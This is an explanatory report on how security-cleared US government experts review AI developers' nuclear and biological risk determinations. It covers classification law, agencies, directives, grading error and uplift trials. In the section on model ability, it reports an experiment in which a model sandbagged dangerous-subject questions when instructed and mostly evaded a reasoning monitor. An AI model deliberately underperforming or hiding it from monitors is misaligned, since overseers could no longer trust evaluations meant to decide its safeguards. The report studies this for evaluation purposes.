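# Security-cleared government review of AI developers' nuclear and biological risk findings

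## The risk findings, the agencies and the kinds of secret involved

Companies that build large AI models test new ones for signs that they could help someone make a nuclear or biological weapon. The company uses its finding to decide which safeguards the model gets and who may use it. In the United States, government experts with security clearances examine some of these models and findings. In the best-known case, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing models from the developer Anthropic in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.

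Cleared experts are brought in because a developer can put weapons questions to its model but cannot fully check whether the answers are correct. Much of the knowledge needed to check them is secret, and the developer's staff and the outside scientists it hires to grade the answers usually have no right to see it. So a developer may state in good faith, after a lot of testing, that its model stays below a dangerous level, and neither the developer nor its critics can fully check the statement.

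### Determinations and thresholds

A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. A *determination* is a developer's or agency's formal finding that a model does or does not reach that threshold.

Risk thresholds tend to be written in words rather than numbers. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 singled out models that could pose a serious risk by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, acquire or use weapons, including nuclear and biological ones. Someone has to decide how much is substantial, and whether a non-expert is any member of the public or a biology graduate with two years in a laboratory. Two honest testers could answer those questions differently and reach opposite determinations about the same model.

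Most thresholds of this kind depend on *uplift*, which is how much a model helps a person with a task beyond what they could do without it. For example, a model that only repeats the contents of a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

If the determination puts a model above the threshold, the developer's policy will typically call for filters on dangerous conversations, tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and perhaps a narrower release. A model below the threshold ships with the ordinary protections. Wrongly placing a model below the threshold is the more serious error, because the developer then releases a dangerous model without the protections required by its policy, and cannot withdraw the weights if they are public. Wrongly placing a model above it blocks some legitimate researchers and loses the developer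 some business, but the developer can soon correct the mistake.

### From a score to a claim

Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they measure something related and use the score to support a claim about risk. The reasoning that connects the score to the claim is called the *validity argument*, and a score means little until someone has set out that argument.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes an example from chemistry, a test called DualChem that the company Scale AI built with the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Its 600 questions cover topics with both harmless and harmful uses, such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts chose the questions, PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, and Scale keeps them private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier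 models, which generally got about 50% of the questions right, and the best got about 67%.

Scale leaves the conclusions to the government. Suppose a developer concluded from a score of 67% that its model would give a novice little help towards a chemical weapon. That conclusion would be sound only if the 600 questions covered what a would-be weapon-maker lacks, rather than chemistry in general, and if correct written answers went with usable help in the laboratory. The score would also have to reflect ability, since a refusal can look like ignorance. The results are mildly reassuring on this point, because the models answered in most cases, even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. Uplift is also a comparison, so the developer would need some evidence about novices working without the model, which a test taken only by models can't provide.

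What a 67% score means for risk also depends on which questions the model got wrong. The score is enough to be useful to a weapon-maker if the errors concern steps that can be looked up, bought or skipped, but even a model that scored 95% could be of little use if it failed on the one step that defeats most attempts. A good chemist can judge several of the other links from published work, but judging which errors matter requires knowing where real weapons efforts succeeded and failed, and governments keep much of that secret.

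### Clearances and need-to-know

A *clearance* is a government's decision, after a background investigation, to trust a person with classified information up to a certain level. The US levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and they follow the damage that disclosure could do. In the Energy Department's current rule on nuclear secrets, the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, Secret means "serious damage" to national security and Top Secret means "exceptionally grave damage". (The eCFR is the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations.)

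People with a security clearance may see particular classified information only if they also need it for their work, a condition that officials call need-to-know. In the United States, this condition predates the atomic bomb project. Quist (2002), in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, traces it to the National Defense Research Council of 1940, a body of civilian scientists who adopted a strict version they called compartmentalization. In Quist's reading, they did so largely to convince the army and navy that academics could keep secrets. The council's secretary later wrote that the practice "can be carried too far, and probably was".

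A Top Secret clearance does not automatically entitle a weapons physicist to see files on biological threats, or a biologist to see bomb designs. A review therefore needs separate reviewers for each subject, and the two groups may be unable to share details with each other.

### Secret by decision, secret from birth

US classified information comes in two main kinds, and for AI the difference between them matters more than the difference between Secret and Top Secret.

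Ordinary *National Security Information* becomes secret only when an official classifies it under Executive Order 13526. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Classified knowledge about biological weapons is generally National Security Information. If a company's model, running on the company's own computers, produces a correct and dangerous piece of biology, the output isn't classified merely because it is correct.

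*Restricted Data* is classified automatically, without an official having to mark it first. The category comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor, which Quist described in 2002 as the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. The eCFR text defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (the material that can fuel a bomb), or the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have declassified or moved to another category. New information that fits the definition counts as classified until the Energy Department's Director of Classification decides otherwise, which lawyers call the "born secret" rule.

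Some National Security Information loses its protection automatically after a set time, but the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which rewrote the rule, notes that Restricted Data never does. Reviewers will also encounter two categories derived from Restricted Data: Formerly Restricted Data, which mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons and is still classified despite its name, and Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information, which concerns other countries' nuclear programmes.

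The Energy Department also has a "no comment" policy for people with access to these categories. The 2018 rule warns that their comments can do damage when published information is, or may be, Restricted Data. In a case from Quist's history, American physicists withheld a measurement on a candidate reactor material in 1940. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, ruled the material out, and spent the war on an alternative they could never get enough of. A remark that the published figure was wrong might have changed their programme. A cleared reviewer who tells a developer which of its model's answers are right takes a similar risk on a smaller scale.

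### When a private model gets it right

What happens, then, if a company's model writes out correct nuclear weapons information that the company never had from the government?

The Energy Department's rule covers private firms, since it applies to any person who generates information with the potential to be Restricted Data, and "person" includes corporations. Zhang and Henderson conclude in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model output with instructions for a nuclear bomb may well communicate Restricted Data in breach of the Act, even if the model assembled it entirely from public sources. Anyone who communicates such data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that others will use it to do so, risks a fine and prison. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law.

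Their main precedent is *United States v. Progressive*. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an account of the hydrogen bomb that the writer Howard Morland had worked out from interviews and open material. The government argued that the danger lay in bringing together concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together, and a federal judge, with some reluctance, blocked publication. The argument fits language models uncomfortably closely, because they are good at combining scattered public material. But the case is a weak precedent, because it produced only a preliminary order from a single trial court. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, before an appeals court could rule.

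Most of what a developer would want to know remains unsettled, including when privately generated information becomes classified. The eCFR text reserves that decision to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, who must make it in writing and can't delegate it. The decision could be read as formally recognizing that the information was always secret, or as making it secret. The 2013 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations did little to resolve this, stating that the department "may classify RD which is privately generated" (RD is Restricted Data). That edition also required a public notice of each such decision, worded to protect both national security and the private party. The special procedure covers only information generated outside a government contract, so the contract under which a developer has its model tested may change who decides.

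The legal status of the model itself is also unclear. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if anyone can retrieve nuclear secrets from publicly released weights, the weights, or some part of them, might be born secret. For a closed model with a working filter, perhaps only the outputs would be. No court has ruled on either idea. If a court found that a set of weights contained Restricted Data, storing them on ordinary commercial systems or letting engineers without clearances access them would presumably become unlawful immediately.

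Intent also matters. In the *Progressive* case, the judge more or less took the publisher's "reason to believe" for granted once the government had shown that the information could do harm. Zhang and Henderson think a court could treat developers the same way, especially those that have publicly warned of nuclear risks from their models. That would be perverse, because the firms that look hardest for the danger would be the most legally exposed.

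Free-speech law may limit these secrecy rules. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a language model, as an amplified form of their own speech, but probably doesn't protect model weights. Courts presume that a government ban on publication is unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Hydrogen bomb designs are among the strongest candidates for that exception. There are few rulings on these questions, according to the paper, because a trial may force the government to reveal more secrets, so officials tend to deal with leaks quietly. When prosecutors charged Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 over documents that included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, they used espionage law rather than the Atomic Energy Act.

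Prosecution of an AI company therefore looks unlikely. The born-secret rule probably has a more immediate effect on testing. A company that pushes its model hard for weapons design information, and gets it, may have created Restricted Data on its own servers that none of its staff can recognise. This is a strong reason not to do such testing without the government. Zhang and Henderson point out that private conversations with officials may suit a handful of large developers, but smaller ones will need a published process.

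### Who does the checking

NNSA is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile and for countering nuclear threats. It can draw on the department's national laboratories, whose staff include cleared specialists. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, do the country's core nuclear weapons research.

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to Carvao (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and makes voluntary testing agreements with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence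 (CAISSI)* gives it the lead on "unclassified evaluations" and lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of its focus. The list does not include nuclear weapons, but the centre is also to work with the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies.

US agencies test AI models together through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records its founding on 20 November 2024, chaired by the AI Safety Institute and with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the ten national laboratories that joined, including the three weapons laboratories. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

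In Britain, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the government body that tests frontier models.

### The directives, 2023 to 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government.
- August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI agree to let the AI Safety Institute test their models before release.
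- October 2024: Biden issues a national security memorandum, NSM-25, which calls on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings. TRAINS follows in November.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes the 2023 order and, as Klare recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), tells senior officials to end his predecessor's measures regulating advanced models.
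- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of models.
- The same week: the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance".
- 29 September 2026: Trump makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI has its new name by late October.
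- October 2026: Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force", the subject of CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

Neither Biden directive is still in force, but the three Trump directives of June and September 2026 are. Cleared review therefore has a weaker basis than its history suggests. The founding announcement of TRAINS presented the taskforce as a way to carry out the now-defunct 2024 memorandum. The public text of the two June 2026 directives does not order any agency to test commercial models for nuclear or biological danger. NSPM-11 comes closest, providing for joint red-teaming (testing a system by trying to make it produce harmful results) with willing companies and for standard test methods at suitable levels of classification. It also calls for a classified annex, which may contain more.

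NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it allows waivers of up to a year on grounds that include "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency could therefore keep testing a company's models after it had stopped buying them.

In July 2026, the law firm Paul, Weiss described the US position as a combination of executive orders, NSPM-11 and export-control directives, with no overarching federal regulations. Congress has since passed no law requiring developers to show their nuclear or biological findings to cleared experts, and the developers that do so have agreed to it.

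## What cleared experts can check in a nuclear risk claim

In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the internet over many steps and writes up what it finds. Developers publish a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) states that the tool "cannot meaningfully assist in the development of radiological or nuclear weapons". It adds that the testers used no US classified information or Restricted Data, which limited what they could assess, and that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy's involvement.

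The argument for a nuclear risk claim moves from the test questions and grading to the model's ability, the help it would give a person, and the danger in the world. Classified knowledge matters a great deal for grading the answers and judging who would benefit from them, but much less for finding out what the model can do.

### What developers concede

OpenAI ran two nuclear tests for that card. One had 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, focused generally on topics relevant to nonproliferation. The other used unclassified but potentially sensitive material to test expert and tacit knowledge (the kind people pick up by doing a job) about radiological and nuclear threats.

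Two months later, OpenAI published a new version of its policy on severe risks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts nuclear and radiological capabilities in a "Research Category" rather than a "Tracked" one. OpenAI measures tracked capabilities at every covered release and sets thresholds that trigger safeguards. For research categories, it promises only to work on threat models and tests. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, including that OpenAI can measure it. The company doesn't say which criterion nuclear weapons fail, but measurability is the obvious candidate. If a model turned out to have dangerous nuclear ability, OpenAI plans to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government, "accounting for the complexity of classified information handling".

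By May 2026 OpenAI was putting this more strongly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, states that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". The framework has three tiers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, but the upper two name only biological and chemical threats, so a model with alarming nuclear knowledge would have no obvious tier.

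The companies' system cards from September 2026 give nuclear weapons little prominence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives determinations for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has sections on chemical and biological risk and on autonomy in its scaling policy evaluations, but its table of contents has no nuclear heading. The models may still have been tested for nuclear risk. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was still working with NNSA on nuclear evaluations, because the sensitivity of the information makes them hard for "a private company acting alone". But readers can't tell from the headline determinations whether the September models passed a nuclear test, failed one or were never given one.

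Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios in 2024 that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". This view gives the agency a role and the company an endorsement, so both have an interest in it. It is mostly right, but more so for some links than for others.

### The questions

A team without clearances can write hard questions about reactor physics, export controls and the history of weapons programmes, and can check that each question has one defensible answer. But it can't tell whether the questions cover the steps that stop people in practice. The team picks its topics from the open literature, which has the most detail on subjects that governments were most willing to see published. An unclassified test may well concentrate on those subjects, even though they matter least to the risk.

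OpenAI had a related problem when testing deep research, which can browse the web. If a model finds the answer key or a discussion of the test online, its score no longer reflects what it can work out for itself. OpenAI concluded that it needed tests whose solutions aren't on the public internet. A company can pay experts to write such tests in most subjects, but many of the unpublished answers worth testing in nuclear weapons belong to governments.

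Cleared experts know those answers and can write questions around them. But a reader could learn from a question which quantity the experts care about, so some of the best questions may be too sensitive to put to a model on a company's ordinary servers.

### Whether the answers are right

An uncleared physicist can grade answers about textbook physics and redo any calculation that starts from published data. But some answers depend on experiments whose results a government has kept secret, and the physicist can judge those only by whether they sound right and agree with what is in print. Quist's history describes a wartime case in which German scientists mismeasured a reactor material. A grader who trusted the German figure would have marked the correct answer wrong.

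Adding more graders doesn't correct mistakes that all of them share. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study by staff at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had four to six experts score each attack plan, and added another expert when two scores differed by three points or more on an 11-point scale. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) This is a sensible way to catch careless or eccentric grading. But experts who learned from the same open literature tend to share its mistakes, and when that leads them to give similar scores, no additional expert is brought in.

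Here is a hypothetical example of how much cleared review could matter. A model answers 100 questions, and uncleared graders accept 80 of the answers. Cleared experts then check all 100 and find that 70% of the accepted answers and 10% of the rejected ones are correct.

| Uncleared grade | Actually correct | Actually wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Rejected | 2 | 18 | 20 |
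| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The true rate is 58%, not 80%. In general, if graders accept a share *a* of the answers, and a fraction *p* of the accepted answers and *q* of the rejected ones are correct, the true rate is *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*. The uncleared score is 22 points too high here because the graders accepted 24 wrong answers but rejected only 2 right ones.

Uncleared graders can also score a model too low, even when they look careful. Suppose strict graders accept only 40 of 100 answers, perhaps because the model's answers keep contradicting published figures. Cleared experts find that 90% of the accepted answers are correct, but so are half of the 60 rejected ones. The true rate is then 66%, far above the uncleared score of 40%. If the developer's policy required extra safeguards from 60% upwards, the first model would get them unnecessarily and the second would ship without them, which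 is the more serious mistake.

Cleared experts therefore need to see some of the rejected answers as well as the accepted ones, but not all of either. Suppose that in the first example they drew 20 accepted and 10 rejected answers at random, and found 14 of the accepted answers and 1 of the rejected answers correct. They would still estimate 58%, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is crude but enough to rule out 80%.

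The error bars in system cards don't account for mistakes in the answer key. OpenAI calculates its confidence intervals by resampling the model's attempts at a fixed set of questions. It warns that this method can understate the uncertainty for small sets because it ignores most of the variation between questions.

The relative gap between 80% and 58% also grows when a task has many steps. If someone needed ten correct answers in a row, couldn't check any of them, and the errors were independent, the chance of success would be about 11% at the higher rate and 0.4% at the lower one. Real projects check their work, so these figures exaggerate the difference for a state with its own laboratories. They may be closer to the truth for a novice, who, like the uncleared grader, can't tell which answers are good.

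### Whether the answers go beyond open sources

A model's answer can be correct and still add nothing to what a good library offers. An uncleared evaluator who finds the answer in print knows it is public, but a failed search shows very little, because the evaluator may have missed an obscure report or one in another language. Cleared experts can check classified records to see whether the answer matches something their government still protects. They may not be free to tell the developer, given the Energy Department's "no comment" policy, and a match doesn't prove that the answer is unavailable to the public, since information can be in print and remain classified.

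The best evidence of how far someone can get on open sources alone comes from the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967. (The "Nth country" was whichever one got the bomb next.) The US weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few physicists to design a nuclear weapon. They had recent doctorates, no experience of weapons work and no access to classified weapons information. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper, and people at the laboratory told them what the result would have been. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible.

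In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, also designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. Zhang and Henderson treat this as a demonstration of how easy it is, and report that the government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute. It is weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment, where people who knew the subject assessed the result. The legal definition of Restricted Data covers weapon design data whether or not the design would work, so the classification does not show that Phillips's design would have worked. But the Livermore physicists also had help that an ordinary reader of open sources lacks, because they received reliable answers about experiments they never ran. Neither case required anyone to obtain the material or build anything.

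This weakens a developer's argument that its model is safe because it has learned no secrets. The Livermore physicists hadn't learned any either, and they produced their design by choosing well among published ideas and working out the rest. A model could do some of that work for someone less able. An uncleared evaluator might trace every fact in an answer to a public source, conclude that the answer was harmless, and miss that the selection of facts was the valuable part.

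The experiment is also somewhat reassuring for developers. If a few good physicists have been able to design a nuclear weapon since the 1960s, then help with design may not be what a state seeking one needs most.

### What the model can do

Judging a model's ability from graded answers mostly takes skill with AI, and clearances help least at this step. It requires finding out whether better prompts, extra tools or further training would bring out more ability than the first round of testing did. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound for this reason. A weapons physicist has no advantage at this work, and may be worse at it than a commercial evaluator who does it every week.

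Refusals are the easier part of the problem. OpenAI counts them as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate of a model's score. On one biology test, this raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the indicative threshold of 80%. A nuclear reviewer could do the same, or ask for a version of the model without refusal training.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to deal with. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to evade detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. The experiment is evidence that Astra can sandbag when instructed to, but not that it does so unprompted. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. Cleared graders would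 do no better, because a deliberately wrong answer about a weapon looks just like an honest mistake.

Cleared experts can help at this stage because they know what to ask next. A specialist who sees a half-right answer may recognise how close it is and ask the model about the missing part, whereas an outsider would probably mark the answer wrong and move on.

### Who would gain from the help

Uplift depends on the person as well as the model, and uncleared researchers can measure it for some people. The nuclear part of a study by Gupta and colleagues had 135 participants, none of whom had taken more than two courses in nuclear science. Some planned with internet search only, some with an unreleased AI model, and some first without the model and then with it. The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model made a statistically significant difference of at least 10% of the scoring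 range, both to plans written from scratch and to revised plans. They found no material uplift in the nuclear part, although expert graders rated 26% of model-assisted cases as reaching expert-level instruction.

The study is large and careful, but its finding of "no material nuclear uplift" applies only to smuggling. The nuclear participants played a black-market smuggler with $75,000 who had to acquire nuclear material, transport it and get it across a border. They didn't have to plan how to design or make a weapon, whereas the chemical and biological plans included production and weaponization.

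Gupta and colleagues based the scenario on real cases, which is a good reason for choosing it. It also suited the available graders. The 11 technical experts for the nuclear part qualified through a finished or well-advanced doctorate, specific weapons expertise, or decades of technical work at reactors. Many people with those backgrounds could judge how a smuggler proposes to handle material, but far fewer could judge whether a model's advice would get a stalled weapons programme moving again.

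To judge whether a model's answers would help a nuclear weapons programme, a reviewer needs to know where programmes got stuck, and most of that history is secret. Cleared experts can draw on their own country's record of failed approaches and on intelligence about other countries. They can then tell which of the model's correct answers remove a real obstacle and which restate something every programme solves early.

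Cleared experts may also know what a particular adversary has already mastered. The same answer from an AI model could save years for a state that is stuck on a problem but be worthless to one that solved it ten years ago. An uncleared evaluator has to assume a generic user with an internet connection, so its estimate of uplift is at best an average over very different users.

Cleared experts can also be wrong about what an adversary knows. They know their own country's programme first-hand, but their view of any other country's is an intelligence estimate. Governments have badly misjudged foreign weapons programmes before, as with Iraq's in 2003. A determination based on what an adversary is thought to know therefore deserves less confidence than one based on whether an answer is correct, even when both come from the same reviewer.

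### From help to danger

Developers have a good argument about the last step in a nuclear risk claim, which is that information alone isn't enough to build a weapon. OpenAI points out that fissile material and the facilities to produce it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to conceal. Anyone can broadly verify this from public sources, and these barriers are a large part of why nuclear terrorism has stayed hypothetical.

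The argument is weaker in the details, where the evidence is more often secret. One such detail is how well guards and inspectors protect material in practice. OpenAI's list of what it needs the Energy Department for includes "processes for securing of nuclear and radiological material" as well as weapons development. Another is concealment. OpenAI's policy defines nuclear risk to include help in developing or gaining access to a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". Whether a model's advice on staying hidden would work depends on what intelligence and customs services can detect, and they don't publish that.

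Some of the records needed to calculate base rates are secret. Gupta and colleagues based their threshold for a reliable attack plan on the success rate of publicly known historical attempts. The experts' average estimate of the nuclear plans' chance of success was 8%, below that threshold. Known attempts are presumably a biased sample of all attempts. Agencies with records of other attempts could revise the threshold, but it isn't obvious whether it would rise or fall.

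The argument from physical barriers is also much stronger for individuals than for states, which can pay for facilities. If a model shortened a state's programme by a year, or made the programme harder to notice, the harm could be very large, and a study of novices with a budget of $75,000 would not detect it.

### What a clean result proves

The AI safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf has objected in WIRED that when cleared experts examine a model and find nothing worrying, this may show only that the model lacked the relevant data.

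This objection hardly matters for the decision to release that particular model, because a model that can't help for lack of the right training material still can't help. It has more force against wider conclusions. If every model so far has come out clean, another clean result won't show whether the reviewers' questions could catch a dangerous one. A clean result also doesn't show that the next model will be safe, since its developer may train it on different data.

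The result also doesn't cover a user who supplies the missing material. Deep research, which could fetch documents from the internet, is a mild case, and a state weapons programme with its own files is a more serious one. A model that had never seen a secret but was very good at physics might be useful to that programme even though it had passed a test based on what it already knew.

Laboratory scientists guard against this ambiguity with a positive control, a sample that should test positive if the test works. A cleared team could do something similar on a classified computer by giving the model documents that contain the missing material and asking the same questions again. If the answers became dangerous, the team would know that its questions can detect danger and that the earlier result reflected missing data. If the answers stayed poor, the model probably couldn't use the material even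 when it had it, which would be longer-lasting reassurance than a result caused by missing data. However, the developer would have to allow a copy of its model onto the classified computer and might never get it back. Anthropic describes a year of red-teaming by NNSA staff in a secure environment, from which the agency learned enough to help build a filter for nuclear conversations, but Anthropic's public account doesn't mention a control of this kind.

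The number of attempts also limits what reviewers can conclude. If they make *n* independent attempts and none produces a dangerous answer, they can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of dangerous answers is below about 3/*n*. After 300 such attempts, the rate could still be 1%, and a user who tried 500 times at that rate would almost certainly get at least one dangerous answer, though they might not recognise it. Red-teamers' attempts aren't really independent, because people repeat the approaches they like, so the true limit is higher. A weapons expert's 300 attempts should be much better aimed than a stranger's, but there is no formula for calculating how much difference that makes.

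## What cleared experts can check in a biological risk claim

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic relied on NNSA to test the model for nuclear risk and ran no nuclear tests of its own. For biological risk, Anthropic had outside firms and non-profits write questions, probe the model and grade mock attack plans, and it published many of the scores in the model's system card.

Most of the relevant biology is public. Much of the science a weapon-maker would need is also needed to develop vaccines, so researchers publish it and universities teach it. Governments do classify some biological knowledge, but biology has no counterpart to the nuclear category of Restricted Data. A developer can therefore keep a correct answer, send it to another grader and debate it with critics, without the legal risk that comes with testing a model on nuclear weapons questions.

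Grading mistakes are also easier to find in biological evaluations than in nuclear ones. Uncleared graders who score a model at 80% on a nuclear risk test when the true figure is 58% can't discover the error by themselves, but biologists who disagree about a laboratory method can often try it on a harmless organism. Such a trial won't show how a dangerous pathogen behaves, which requires a high-containment laboratory, or whether a weapon would work, which no commercial evaluator could test.

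Biology lacks the best physical barrier against nuclear weapons. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) contrasts fissile material, which governments can control, with biological threats, which start from materials that are abundant in nature. If a model contains too much information about bombs, its developer can still point to the scarcity of fissile material. In biology, more of the protection comes from the difficulty of the work, which a model might reduce, so biological determinations depend heavily on measuring uplift.

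### Uplift on paper and at the bench

Researchers measure uplift much as they test drugs, by randomly assigning people to do a task with or without a model and comparing the results. In two February 2026 trials, novices did different kinds of biological work, with very different outcomes.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on tasks that people can do at a computer. Novices with AI models reached an accuracy of over 17%, against about 5% for those with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which several developers use, the novices' average rose from 5% to 28% with AI models. Anthropic uses a figure of 22% for the expert average on that test, although its version may differ from the one in the study.

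The other trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), took place in a laboratory, where 153 novices attempted a series of virology tasks. Three of the tasks made up the core sequence, which 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with just the internet (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to show that models help on paper but not at the bench. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Among participants who stayed to the end, 80% of those with a model succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without one. This suggests that models help with some practical steps, but the evidence is weak because excluding dropouts undoes part of the benefit of random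 assignment. Developers have also released much stronger models since mid-2025.

Planning exercises have mostly found that access to AI models has little effect. Gupta and colleagues saw no material uplift in their nuclear smuggling scenario. They ran similar exercises for chemical, biological and radiological attacks, and confirmed material uplift only for the radiological ones. They also describe an earlier trial by the research organisation RAND, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks. Plans from teams with summer 2023 models were not significantly more viable than plans from teams without them.

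Brent and McKelvey (2025), also at RAND, were more worried. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they used worked examples to argue that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Their argument and the trial results could both be right, because trials measure how the average recruit performs, with limited time and no wish to hurt anyone, while the danger comes from an unusual person who may keep trying for years.

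Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials and sorted the difficulties reported into nine groups. (RCTs are randomised controlled trials.) Researchers can test only a few routes to a weapon in each trial, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others. They can't recruit real attackers, so students and professionals stand in for them. Developers sometimes update a model during a trial, and people in the control group can secretly use AI. Users also get better at working with models, so a result goes out of date even if the model stays the same.

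Classified knowledge helps with choosing routes and stand-ins, because cleared experts may know which routes real groups have tried and what sort of people those groups included. The other problems need a good experimentalist, and a clearance doesn't help solve them.

Outsiders also struggle to find out what a trial involved. One interviewee complained that system cards often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no developer's report met its standard for describing chemical and biological tests. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 trials discussed in the interviews, for commercial or security reasons. Much of the missing detail is presumably confidential rather than classified, so a reviewer could see it by signing a non-disclosure agreement.

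The US government has begun to standardise methods for evaluating uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026, with comments open until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) The draft comes from CAISSI, and for now a reviewer can cite it only as a proposal. Publishing it fits the centre's unclassified remit, since the method for running a fair trial isn't secret, even when some of the facts needed to make the trial realistic are secret.

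Researchers don't yet agree on the vocabulary either. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. In the laboratory trial, for example, the group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company measured this help against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. Fixing the date was sensible because ordinary search engines now include a lot of AI, so a control group that uses them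 is also using AI.

Anthropic's biological tests included an uplift trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic reported this as a 2.53-fold uplift. Every participant made at least one critical error.

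Anthropic had decided beforehand that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but the company considered it too close to rule out the threshold. That was the right decision with groups this small. The median trial that Paskov and colleagues heard about had 110 participants. If the control group had scored 2.5 points lower, Opus 4's uplift would have been 2.8 times.

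No model could have reached the upper mark, an uplift of 5 times. The control group scored 25%, so even a model whose users wrote perfect plans would have shown an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic also had an alternative upper mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the gap between the two scores, it was also out of reach, since the largest possible gap was 0.75. A reviewer can notice this from the published numbers, without a clearance.

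The other tests gave mixed results.

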